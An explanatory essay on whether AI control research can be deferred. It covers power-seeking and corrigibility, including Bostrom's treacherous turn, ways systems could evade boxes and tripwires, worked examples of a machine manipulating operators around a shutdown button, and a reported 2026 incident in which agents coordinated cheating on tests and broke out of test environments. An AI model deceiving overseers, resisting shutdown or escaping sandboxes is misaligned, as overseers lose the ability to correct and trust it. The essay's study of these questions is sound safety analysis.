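LeCun returned to the subject in May 2024, when a researcher leaving OpenAI called for urgent work on controlling AI much smarter than people. He replied that this could wait until somebody had at least "the beginning of a hint" of how to build something smarter than a house cat. Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* reports that he chose cats because they have a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and a capacity for planning. His full post, reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, sets the aviation comparison in 1925. LeCun wrote that long-haul jets became safe through decades of careful engineering and "iterative refinements", with no magical recipe, and he expected the same for intelligent machines.

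Yann LeCun is right about the details, since nobody in 1925 could have said how often to inspect a turbine blade. But the history of aviation is less comforting than he suggested. When he used the comparison in a 2023 interview with TIME, the magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's air safety. The aviation industry survived its crashes and learned from them, but humanity may not be able to do the same if a superintelligence escapes control.

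LeCun told TIME that he had already been thinking about safety for years, and that he would hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke them. He said that designing these guardrails would be somewhat like designing laws for people. He has also published a high-level sketch of an AI architecture that he considers controllable. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of that sketch, argues that there is a hard unsolved problem in the Intrinsic Cost module, which determines what the system tries to avoid. Whether or not the critique is right, it shows that people can look for flaws in a control method before anyone builds the machine. LeCun's argument gives more reason to think early work will be incomplete than to think it will be useless.

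LeCun's confidence also depends on his low opinion of current AI. According to the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he agrees with many safety researchers that standard language models are uncontrollable, but thinks they are too weak to be a threat. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that machines will some day match humans in all domains, but that current systems come nowhere near understanding the physical world as well as people and animals do.

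In October 2026, LeCun still had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). In Seoul that month, he said that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear. He also held that current AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, in Korean). The software exception is awkward for his argument, because AI systems and most of the safeguards around them are software.

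### Canaries

Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Ng was right for the time being, but he also said what would change his mind. His article *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization* appeared in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, and *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces it with a reply to each point. Etzioni proposed to watch for "canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of bad air. He suggested four:

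- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a person does who decides to learn to drive and works out what to practise;
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people;
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues, as well as read scans;
- AI that passes limited versions of the Turing test, for example by holding a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

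To show how far off the last of these was, Etzioni told Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what he should do, but Alexa could not answer. He wrote that if a canary did collapse, people would have "ample time" to design robust off-switches and agree on red lines before human-level AI arrived.

Unlike Ng and LeCun, Etzioni named events that would show it was time to start, which he called canaries. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) later developed a method for choosing such warning signs with the help of experts. Etzioni expected the canaries to leave "ample time" to prepare. The objection is that they would be good signs of human-level AI, but for that very reason would leave little time. A car that copes with every situation on the road, or an AI doctor that can handle any patient, needs much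 of the general ability that the canary is supposed to signal in advance. Etzioni did not estimate how long the warning would last, or how long it would take to develop safeguards if work began only then.

When Etzioni wrote, AI was already improving at conversation, one of his canaries. Questions like the one about the trophy, which require working out what "it" refers to, belong to a standard test called Winograd schemas. One reader of the reply pointed out that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had raised the best score on that test from 63 to 71 per cent, against about 92 per cent for humans. Chatbots now hold substantive conversations on almost any topic, so by Etzioni's own standard that canary is dead. Developers have since had several years to work on alignment, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, still does not consider it solved.

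### Would later researchers do the work better?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that the same money and effort will achieve more later. He assumed that AI will develop as energy and transport did, with many suppliers competing, abilities improving gradually, and people dealing with most problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules a firm's taxis stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Firms and armies already have ways to deal with managers or officers who stop answering to the people they work for, and Hanson thought that liability insurance could cover much of the harm to bystanders.

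On this view, early work on control has two disadvantages. People have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how they did concrete tasks, and for future AI those details don't exist yet. Early work also spends money that could be invested to fund more research later. At a return of 3 per cent a year above inflation, money doubles in about 23 years, so a fund that could pay ten researchers in 2022 could pay about twenty in 2045 if their real wages stayed the same.

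Hanson said his argument would fail if progress came in large lumps, because a few breakthroughs could then lift one system so far above all others that competitors could no longer keep it in check. He found this implausible because mental tasks are so varied that many small jumps should average out into fairly smooth growth. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that it is usually best to wait until problems "show themselves in a substantial form", and that the dispute comes down to whether AI is an exception.

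Critics in the forum discussion *Linkpost* replied that sudden jumps are only one reason for concern. The taxi example suggests another. The firm can use its scheduler without understanding it because stranded passengers complain within minutes. But when nobody can check an AI's work, nobody knows to complain, and this can happen even if its abilities grow gradually.

Eight years earlier, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord, who took the risk more seriously than Hanson, had described a similar advantage of waiting. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. Somebody who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that it was the wrong kind, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make the work easy. Ord thought it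 quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

He did not conclude that people should do nothing in the meantime, because he saw four reasons to do some kinds of work early:

- Correcting a wrong course saves more the sooner it happens.
- Skills and better organisation pay off for longer if people acquire them early.
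- Work that attracts money or people multiplies itself, and Ord thought that an early hour spent on recruiting could produce a hundred hours later.
- Some research has serial depth, meaning that each stage must be complete before the next begins, as with the storeys of a skyscraper.

Serial depth is the most direct reply to Hanson's point about money. Twenty researchers cannot do in one year what ten would do in two if the second year's work depends on the results of the first. Ord was least certain about this factor, because examples from business suggested a lead of only a couple of years. He estimated that recruiting and planning could plausibly be worth ten times as much if people did them early, which would make them a hundred times better than specific research at the same date.

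Ord assumed that most of the risk lay 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey whose median answer put roughly human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. He therefore recommended preparatory work over the next decade and more research on specific risks after that, which meant from about 2024, or earlier if human-level AI looked likely to come sooner. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. This uncertainty makes it riskier to leave most of the work until the end.

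### Progress in spite of the danger

In passages from his 1988 book *Mind Children* that lukeprog reproduces, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence". He still favored rushing to build them, because he thought people had "very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve or a major asteroid will strike, and that a larger, more diverse and more competent culture can deal with such dangers better. He added that a culture that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever".

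The mathematics behind that last remark is sound. If the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. If growth instead halves the risk every century, starting from 1 per cent, the chance of surviving forever is about 98 per cent.

But this is an argument for growth, and it doesn't show that a delay would do much harm. Suppose natural disasters big enough to end humanity strike once in a million years. Spending fifty years on control before building the machines would then add an extinction risk of about 1 in 20,000. Anyone who believes, as Moravec did, that the machines themselves threaten human existence should probably accept that risk. Delay is worse for people who are alive now and hope that superintelligence will cure their diseases. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a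 working paper, considers the timing from the standpoint of existing people and expressly sets aside the question of which date would be safest for humanity.

Rivalry is a stronger reason for haste. Moravec noted that machines merely as clever as people would have "enormous advantages in competitive situations". In 1966 Cade, another writer in lukeprog's timeline, predicted that the major nations would have to hand control to machines or submit to countries that had already done so. Rivalry may explain why governments and companies build such machines without waiting for a method of control, but it is no reason to expect them to find one later.

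### What machine learning did to understanding

Most of the arguments for waiting assume, as Samuel did, that people will understand their machines well enough to correct them. This is reasonable for ordinary software, because a programmer writes the rules, and a reviewer can trace the paths through the code or prove that it meets a specification. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* reported that researchers' ability to review neural networks in this way was much more limited. One network they studied told woks from frying pans partly by shape, as they expected, but it had also learned that woks tend to contain noodles, a rule no programmer had written. Adding noodles to a corner of the picture fooled it 45 per cent of the time.

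*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, describes neural networks as grown like plants rather than constructed like bridges. Its example of steam engines favours deferral, since engineers ran them for a long time before understanding the mechanics, and the attempt to understand them gave rise to thermodynamics. But according to the essay, developers currently steer their models by prodding them and observing what they do, without really knowing why the prodding did or did not work. This is a problem for LeCun's iterative refinement. After an air crash, investigators look for the part that failed, and engineers redesign it. But developers can retrain a misbehaving network until the behaviour stops and still not know what caused it or whether it will return in a new situation.

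Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to close this gap by working out what the parts of a network do. They can start by showing a network many inputs and recording when each neuron (a simple unit that passes on a number) becomes active. A neuron that responded only to dogs would presumably represent dogs, but researchers studying an image network found one that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) explains superposition, the theory that many researchers adopted to account for them. If each neuron represents one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons can hold at most 1,000 concepts. It can hold more if each concept is a pattern across several neurons, but then no neuron makes much sense by itself.

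By the mid-2020s some of the field's founders doubted that anyone would fully solve this. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, as saying in 2019 that people don't really know how neural networks work. Bengio said in October 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he did not expect people ever to interpret what happens inside them. He hoped instead to split the process an AI uses to reach its answers into parts that people can interpret.

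### Are most neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay arguing that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata had helped to create the view that the essay disputes. In 2023, at OpenAI, he interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he returned to the same model with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

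He also reinterpreted the neuron that responds to cats and cars. Both have a pointed, V-shaped outline, and the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes lower its activity. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one job and adds related ones during training. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* gives an example from a language model, where a neuron responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the network had combined them at random.

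The essay's most widely quoted figure is Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90 per cent of "poles" in a newer model, Qwen3-32B, have one main job. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and its negative activity, which are counted separately. About 7 per cent of poles have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Some people at OpenAI greeted the result as a historic moment. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called it great work but warned that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models. The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent, by contrast, is within a single model. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the result depends far more on what counts as one meaning.

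Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also doubts that understanding most neurons one at a time would give a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The objection is serious because an overseer who wants to rule out a dangerous plan needs to know what the neurons do in combination, and a correct list of their individual meanings would only be a start.

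Cammarata's reading of GPT-2 XL came seven years after the model's 2019 release and needed tools that did not exist when OpenAI built it. Hanson and Ord could fairly cite this as an argument for deferral, since later researchers did better. Wiener could have cited it against deferral, because people used and extended the technology for those seven years without that understanding. The delay was much shorter for Qwen3-32B, which appeared in 2025. Goodfire has since recorded the neuron activity of a model with a trillion parameters, but when the essay appeared, Cammarata called his thesis a working hypothesis and had yet to publish the technical paper behind it.

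## Why would a superintelligent system be hard to control?

The main arguments that control would be hard are older than the networks Cammarata studies, and they don't depend on how a machine works inside. In 2003 Bostrom described a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it were powerful enough, it would turn the Earth, including the people on it, into paperclips and machines for making them. Bostrom didn't expect this to happen, but used the story to show that a machine could be disastrous without malice or malfunction, because its makers had given it a harmless-sounding goal. Over the next eighteen years he and others developed the story into an argument with separate premises, and Alexander Turner and colleagues turned one of those premises into a theorem.

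### Two agency problems

*Superintelligence 13* describes how Bostrom's 2014 book splits the principal-agent problem in two. The first problem is between the sponsor who pays for an AI project and the people who carry it out. Humans have long dealt with problems like this, and familiar tools such as contracts and audits help. The second, which Bostrom called the "second principal-agent problem", is between the project and the system it builds. An employer can usually watch how a new employee behaves and extend trust gradually. Bostrom thought this unsafe with a superintelligence, because a system with bad goals could behave well until it was strong enough not to need to (he called this the "treacherous turn").

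He therefore looked for methods that do not rely on a record of good behaviour and described four kinds of capability control and four of motivation selection.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability control** | | |
| Boxing | Allows the system only a few channels to the outside world | The system may persuade or trick the people at the other end |
| Incentives | Makes cooperation pay, through rewards or through dependence on other systems of similar strength | A system that becomes strong enough can seize the reward or ignore the others |
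| Stunting | Restricts the system's abilities or information | Too little leaves it dangerous and too much leaves it useless |
| Tripwires | Shut the system down if a test detects trouble | A system cleverer than the testers may find the tests and evade them |
| **Motivation selection** | | |
| Direct specification | The makers write down the rules or goals | Almost any wording has consequences the makers did not foresee |
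| Domesticity | Gives the system modest aims, such as answering questions with little effect on the world | "Little effect" is itself hard to define |
| Indirect normativity | Tells the system how to work out what people would want, and to act on that | A mistake in the instructions carries over into the values it arrives at |
| Augmentation | Starts with a mind that has decent motives, such as a human one, and makes it more intelligent | The motives may change on the way, and makers who build an AI from scratch have no such mind to start with |

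Any of the motivation selection methods could leave a system with slightly wrong motives. Bostrom argues that a slightly wrong goal in a machine could do much more harm than a slightly dishonest cashier, who costs a shop owner a little money. His argument rests on two premises he set out in a 2012 paper.

### Almost any goal, much the same means

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. Being good at achieving goals doesn't determine which goals a system has. A brilliant chess player, for example, can use the same skill to lose on purpose. The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom added that it does not imply that makers could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they liked.

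Instrumental convergence is the claim that systems with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced systems will tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody specifically counteracts them. Bostrom's list is similar but adds better technology.

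The least obvious reason is that a system has an incentive to keep its current goals. Suppose somebody offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill them if he took it. A machine that wants to make paperclips has the same kind of reason to stop its makers from giving it a new goal.

Instrumental convergence also gives the machine a reason to stay on, which I. J. Good's 1970 story about the power switch left out. In Russell's example, someone tells a robot to fetch the coffee. Nobody has to program the robot to value its own survival, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

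Bostrom's argument needs both premises, and either could be true without the other. If orthogonality is false because sufficiently intelligent machines always develop good goals, a superintelligence might still gather resources and resist shutdown, but for good ends. Leaving control for later would then be fairly safe, since the problem would shrink as machines improved. If instrumental convergence is false, a machine might have a pointless goal, such as computing more digits of pi, but it would usually have no reason to take anyone's computers or resist being switched off. Only goals harmful in themselves would be dangerous, and the makers could correct most mistakes as they do with other products.

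Even together, the two premises don't show that a superintelligence will have bad goals, or any goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, begins her outline of the usual argument with a separate premise, that superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed. One reason to expect this is that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a machine could not play chess or direct air traffic without wanting anything, and adds that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something random. So the argument also needs a reason to think that people who try to give a machine a good goal will fail.

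### Machines with a fixed objective

Russell gave one reason in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He objected to what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and judge the machine's intelligence by how well it achieves that objective. This works for chess, where winning is all that matters. In most other tasks, people leave nearly everything they care about out of the objective, because another person would take it for granted.

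*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read the whole medical literature, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. This plan does well on the objective, which includes only speed and a cure. The makers could add a penalty for giving people cancer, but then the system would look for the fastest plan that the penalty doesn't cover. A more capable system can consider more plans, so it is more likely to find one that exploits something the makers forgot to rule out.

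A machine that is certain of its objective also has no reason to heed people's objections, which can only slow it down. Russell proposed making machines uncertain about what people want, so that an attempt to switch one off gives it evidence about their preferences. He and his colleagues analysed this case as the "off-switch game".

Thorstad thinks the cancer example applies to machines whose goals someone has to write as a simple formula, but not to language models. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The test is evidence against the picture of a machine that takes every instruction literally. But it shows that the model understands what people want, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about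 a system's own goals. A system could understand human goals without sharing them, as a fraudster can understand honesty without being honest.

Developers also give systems fixed objectives in training, by rewarding them according to some measurable score. Thorstad describes an agent whose score depended on how few dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He argues that such examples mostly involve very simple systems, and that mistakes become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. That may be true of mistakes in general, but Russell worries about the few that remain once a system is powerful enough to act on them.

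### A theorem about keeping options open

For years the case for instrumental convergence consisted of examples. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) proved a version of it using Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In this model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. Its action in each state determines the chances of each next state, and a reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. Turner and colleagues asked what can be said about optimal policies when nobody knows the reward function.

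A toy case shows the idea. An agent has to make one irreversible choice. It can enter a shutdown state or one of three other states, A, B and C, and it will stay wherever it goes. The agent is patient, meaning that it maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the reward of the final state matters. Now draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. Ties have probability zero, and nothing favours one state over another, so each has a 1 in 4 chance of having the highest reward. Therefore

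P(avoiding shutdown is optimal) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

If a system is equally likely to prefer shutdown or any of *n* alternatives, the probability that it prefers an alternative is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99 per cent for 99 alternatives. The calculation does not assume that the system wants to survive, only that shutdown is one of several possible outcomes.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by taking the best an agent could do from a given state under each possible reward function and averaging the results:

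POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the present state, because the agent cannot change where it already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the toy case, a patient agent has power 4/5 before it chooses, the average of the highest of four draws, and power 1/2 once it has shut down, the average of a single draw.

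The theorem applies to any set of rewards, not only independently drawn ones, and considers every way of reassigning them to the states. If the rewards in the toy case are 10, 3, 2 and 1, the 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of the 24 possible arrangements and on another state in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove that whenever a patient agent could instead settle in at least two other states, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least as many arrangements as shutting down is, and for some sets of rewards it is optimal for more. Their example is the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies at once gets a single "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's real score.

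### What the theorem assumes

The proof covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely find optimal policies in complicated environments and that most real tasks are only partly observable, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality, and its result holds for a wide range of "retargetable" decision-makers, which choose different outcomes when somebody changes a setting such as the goal.

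A more serious limitation is that the theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally. Developers don't choose rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues note that they usually try to specify good ones. The researchers also didn't prove that power-seeking agents harm anyone, but they conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad uses an example to show how much depends on the way end states are counted. Suppose the makers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine end states and there are still three others, the best of the twelve lies in Dreamland with probability 9/12, again 3/4, and the agent now tends to confine itself. One could object that an agent would value nine ways of counting sheep about equally,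 so they should count as one. But then A, B and C can count as three only if the agent cares about the differences between them. In the real world it probably would, since a future with a working machine in it can go in many more directions than one without. The theorem cannot be used to work out how much difference that makes for a particular machine.

Training adds a further difficulty for arguments that count possible goals, because it strongly favours some solutions over others. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope illustrated this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A counting argument would have predicted that the network would fail on new sums, since almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the others wrong. Counting the possible goals therefore reveals little about which goals training will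 produce. Turner now agrees that his two papers are irrelevant to the question, and says that he misdirected thousands of hours into such theorems. The papers still show that a machine needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown, but they don't show how likely any real system is to do so.

### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

LeCun's case for waiting rests partly on off switches and built-in guardrails. He also holds that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, and that people who fear it does are projecting human nature onto machines. Turner and colleagues cite him and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador among those who make this objection.

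Bostrom could accept most of LeCun's objection, because the orthogonality thesis also implies that intelligence brings no particular goal with it. But instrumental convergence doesn't require a drive to dominate. The agent in the toy case has no instincts, and it avoids shutdown three times out of four because it would usually do better elsewhere. LeCun's objection works against films in which robots resent their masters, but to answer Bostrom he needs his other claim, that engineers can build in objectives that rule out harmful behaviour. This is direct specification, and it has the weakness Bostrom saw in that method.

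### How much power would be enough?

A better objection is that a machine might find power useful but still limit how far it would go to get it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: power would help an agent achieve most goals, agents will therefore tend to pursue power, and they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. People often argue for the first claim and then conclude the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor.

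Gallow tested the thesis with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asked which choices they would favour. He found three biases:

- Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. The effect can be small. In one illustration with three acts, she picks the most predictable about 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable about 29 per cent.
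- She tends to keep her present desires, as Bostrom said.
- She tends to choose acts that allow more choices later, for much the same reason as the agent in the toy case.

Gallow found no general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. Keeping options open can even conflict with survival. Suppose Sia, a hypothetical AI with random desires, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she lives. She is more likely to play, because more of her possible plans begin with playing. Gallow concludes that the biases he did find support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly.

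Other philosophers have questioned the remaining items. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, Gandhi has no reason to refuse the pill unless his goals themselves give him one. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

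A defender of Bostrom can reply that nobody is going to give a superintelligence random desires. Companies and armies want machines for large tasks, such as making as much money as possible or winning a war, and more resources nearly always help with those. Gallow mentions a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, where hoarding resources would just delay the delivery. The disagreement therefore depends on how open-ended the goals of future systems will be and how strongly other values will restrain them, which neither the theorem nor Gallow's results can settle.

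Some evidence now comes from real systems. In August 2026, researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The agents had received test tasks that, by mistake, were impossible to complete honestly. More than 1,200 of them set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environments. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, though they had no specific plan for it. This is close to what Omohundro predicted. But some agents gave up their own environments to pass information to the rest, so they did not put their own survival first. The incident supports Thorstad's second claim much better than his third.

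### Is AI easy to control?

In a 2023 essay, Belrose and Pope argued that AI is easy to control, and put the risk that it will cause human extinction at about 1 per cent. Their main reason is that developers can read and change every connection in a neural network, whereas Bostrom's shop owner cannot look inside the cashier's head. Developers change the connections by gradient descent, a procedure that calculates how a small change to each one would affect the system's score and then adjusts them all at once. If a system were secretly planning murder, Belrose and Pope argue, some of its circuitry would be used for the plot instead of the task, and gradient descent would tend to rebuild that circuitry into something more useful. Developers can also reset a system's memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which psychologists cannot do with people.

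*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* replies that having a network's connections is very different from understanding them, and that interpretability research is slow. Cammarata's results may have narrowed that gap since then. Gradient descent also works without anyone understanding the network, which is an advantage over anything an employer can do. But it adjusts the network to improve its training score, so if a plot takes up very little of the network and never affects that score, gradient descent has little to correct.

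In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes objects that Pope and Belrose's essay takes its evidence from language models. He expects powerful AI to work more like a brain and to keep learning while it runs. A person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Experiments on such a system would also go out of date quickly, since it would change whenever it read something new. Belrose answered that the arguments do not depend on language models and hold wherever developers can adjust the system's insides directly. Byrnes concedes that many of the optimistic claims would seem plausible if future AI were trained like the language models of 2023, though he finds some pessimistic ones plausible too.

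He would remain pessimistic even if there were an easy technical solution, because people might not use it. Somebody who badly wants to win a war or make a fortune may decide that the best way is to build an AI that wants the same thing just as badly. Others may give an AI aspirations of its own out of curiosity, or because they think it unethical to build machines without them. An easy solution protects people only if everyone capable of building such an AI uses it.

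## Can a system be built to accept correction and shutdown?

Byrnes doubts that people would use an easy technical solution to the control problem, but nobody has one yet. Nobody has even solved the much smaller problem of building an advanced system that lets people switch it off and change its goals. Solving that would help anyone who wants to leave the rest for later, because the system's makers could get its goals wrong at first and correct them afterwards. Researchers call this property corrigibility, and they have mostly studied its simplest form, a machine with an off button.

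### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction. Such a system tolerates or assists their attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it does not manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also stays correctable as it changes, and builds other systems only if they are corrigible too. Soares and colleagues thought that failure to achieve this would be reason enough to give up on a project.

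Soares and colleagues wanted a machine with no incentive to resist correction or shutdown, because a machine with that incentive may eventually find a way. They compared penalising the machine for deceiving people or blocking the button to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element. They objected that the machine would then look for a loophole in the penalty, as in Russell's cancer example.

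To study the problem in miniature, they imagined a machine with a shutdown button and set five requirements. The machine should:

- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not try to prevent this, as Good's 1970 machine did by choosing its own operators;
- not try to get the button pressed;
- build other machines only if they obey the button too;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

A programmer can easily make a simple machine stop at the press of a button, but this becomes difficult when the machine is capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking people out of using it, or building a successor without one.

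### Making the machine indifferent

Suppose a machine earns 10 points for finishing its task and 2 points for shutting down, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its operators will press the shutdown button before it finishes. Persuading them to be more trusting would lower its task score by 1 point but cut that chance to 10 per cent. Leaving the operators alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points on average. Persuading them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 points, so the machine persuades them.

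A bigger reward for shutting down creates the opposite problem. If shutting down earns 20 points, the machine can expect 15 points by leaving the operators alone, but 18.9 by giving up 1 point to raise the chance that they press the button to 90 per cent. Soares and colleagues point out that such a machine might do harm on purpose to make its programmers press the button. The rewards for shutting down and carrying on must be equal, here 10 points each, for the machine to gain nothing from either kind of manipulation.

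This balance is easy to upset. A machine that wins a lottery can suddenly achieve much more by carrying on, so it again has a reason to avoid shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference that adjusts the reward as circumstances change. Let *U*ₙ be the machine's normal score and *U*ₛ a score for shutting down properly. If the machine takes action *a* and someone then presses the button, it receives *U*ₛ plus a correction:

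*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed, *a*].

The correction adds the score the machine would have expected without the press and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Whatever the machine does, its expected total is the same with or without a press, so it will not give up any of its normal score to change the chance of one. It still shuts down after a press, because by then the correction is fixed and only *U*ₛ depends on what it does next.

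Soares and colleagues proved these properties and then showed why they were not enough. Before the button is pressed, the system chooses exactly as if nobody will ever press it. If it is writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make that machinery respond to the button, because the response matters only if the button is pressed, and the system ignores that possibility when it chooses.

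The machine can also have a reason to press the button itself. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. But suppose it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10, and the correction gives the machine the same score after tails. The machine therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news" and thought that a different way of reasoning about causes might fix it. They found the building-site problem harder.

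Even the meaning of "shut down" was unclear. A machine that stops immediately while operating a crane may injure somebody, but one that first dismantles everything it has started might need to run for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem remained wide open.

### The off-switch game

They had also considered making a machine uncertain about its goal, but doubted that this would be enough. For example, a machine told to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

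*The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague, models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0.

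| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
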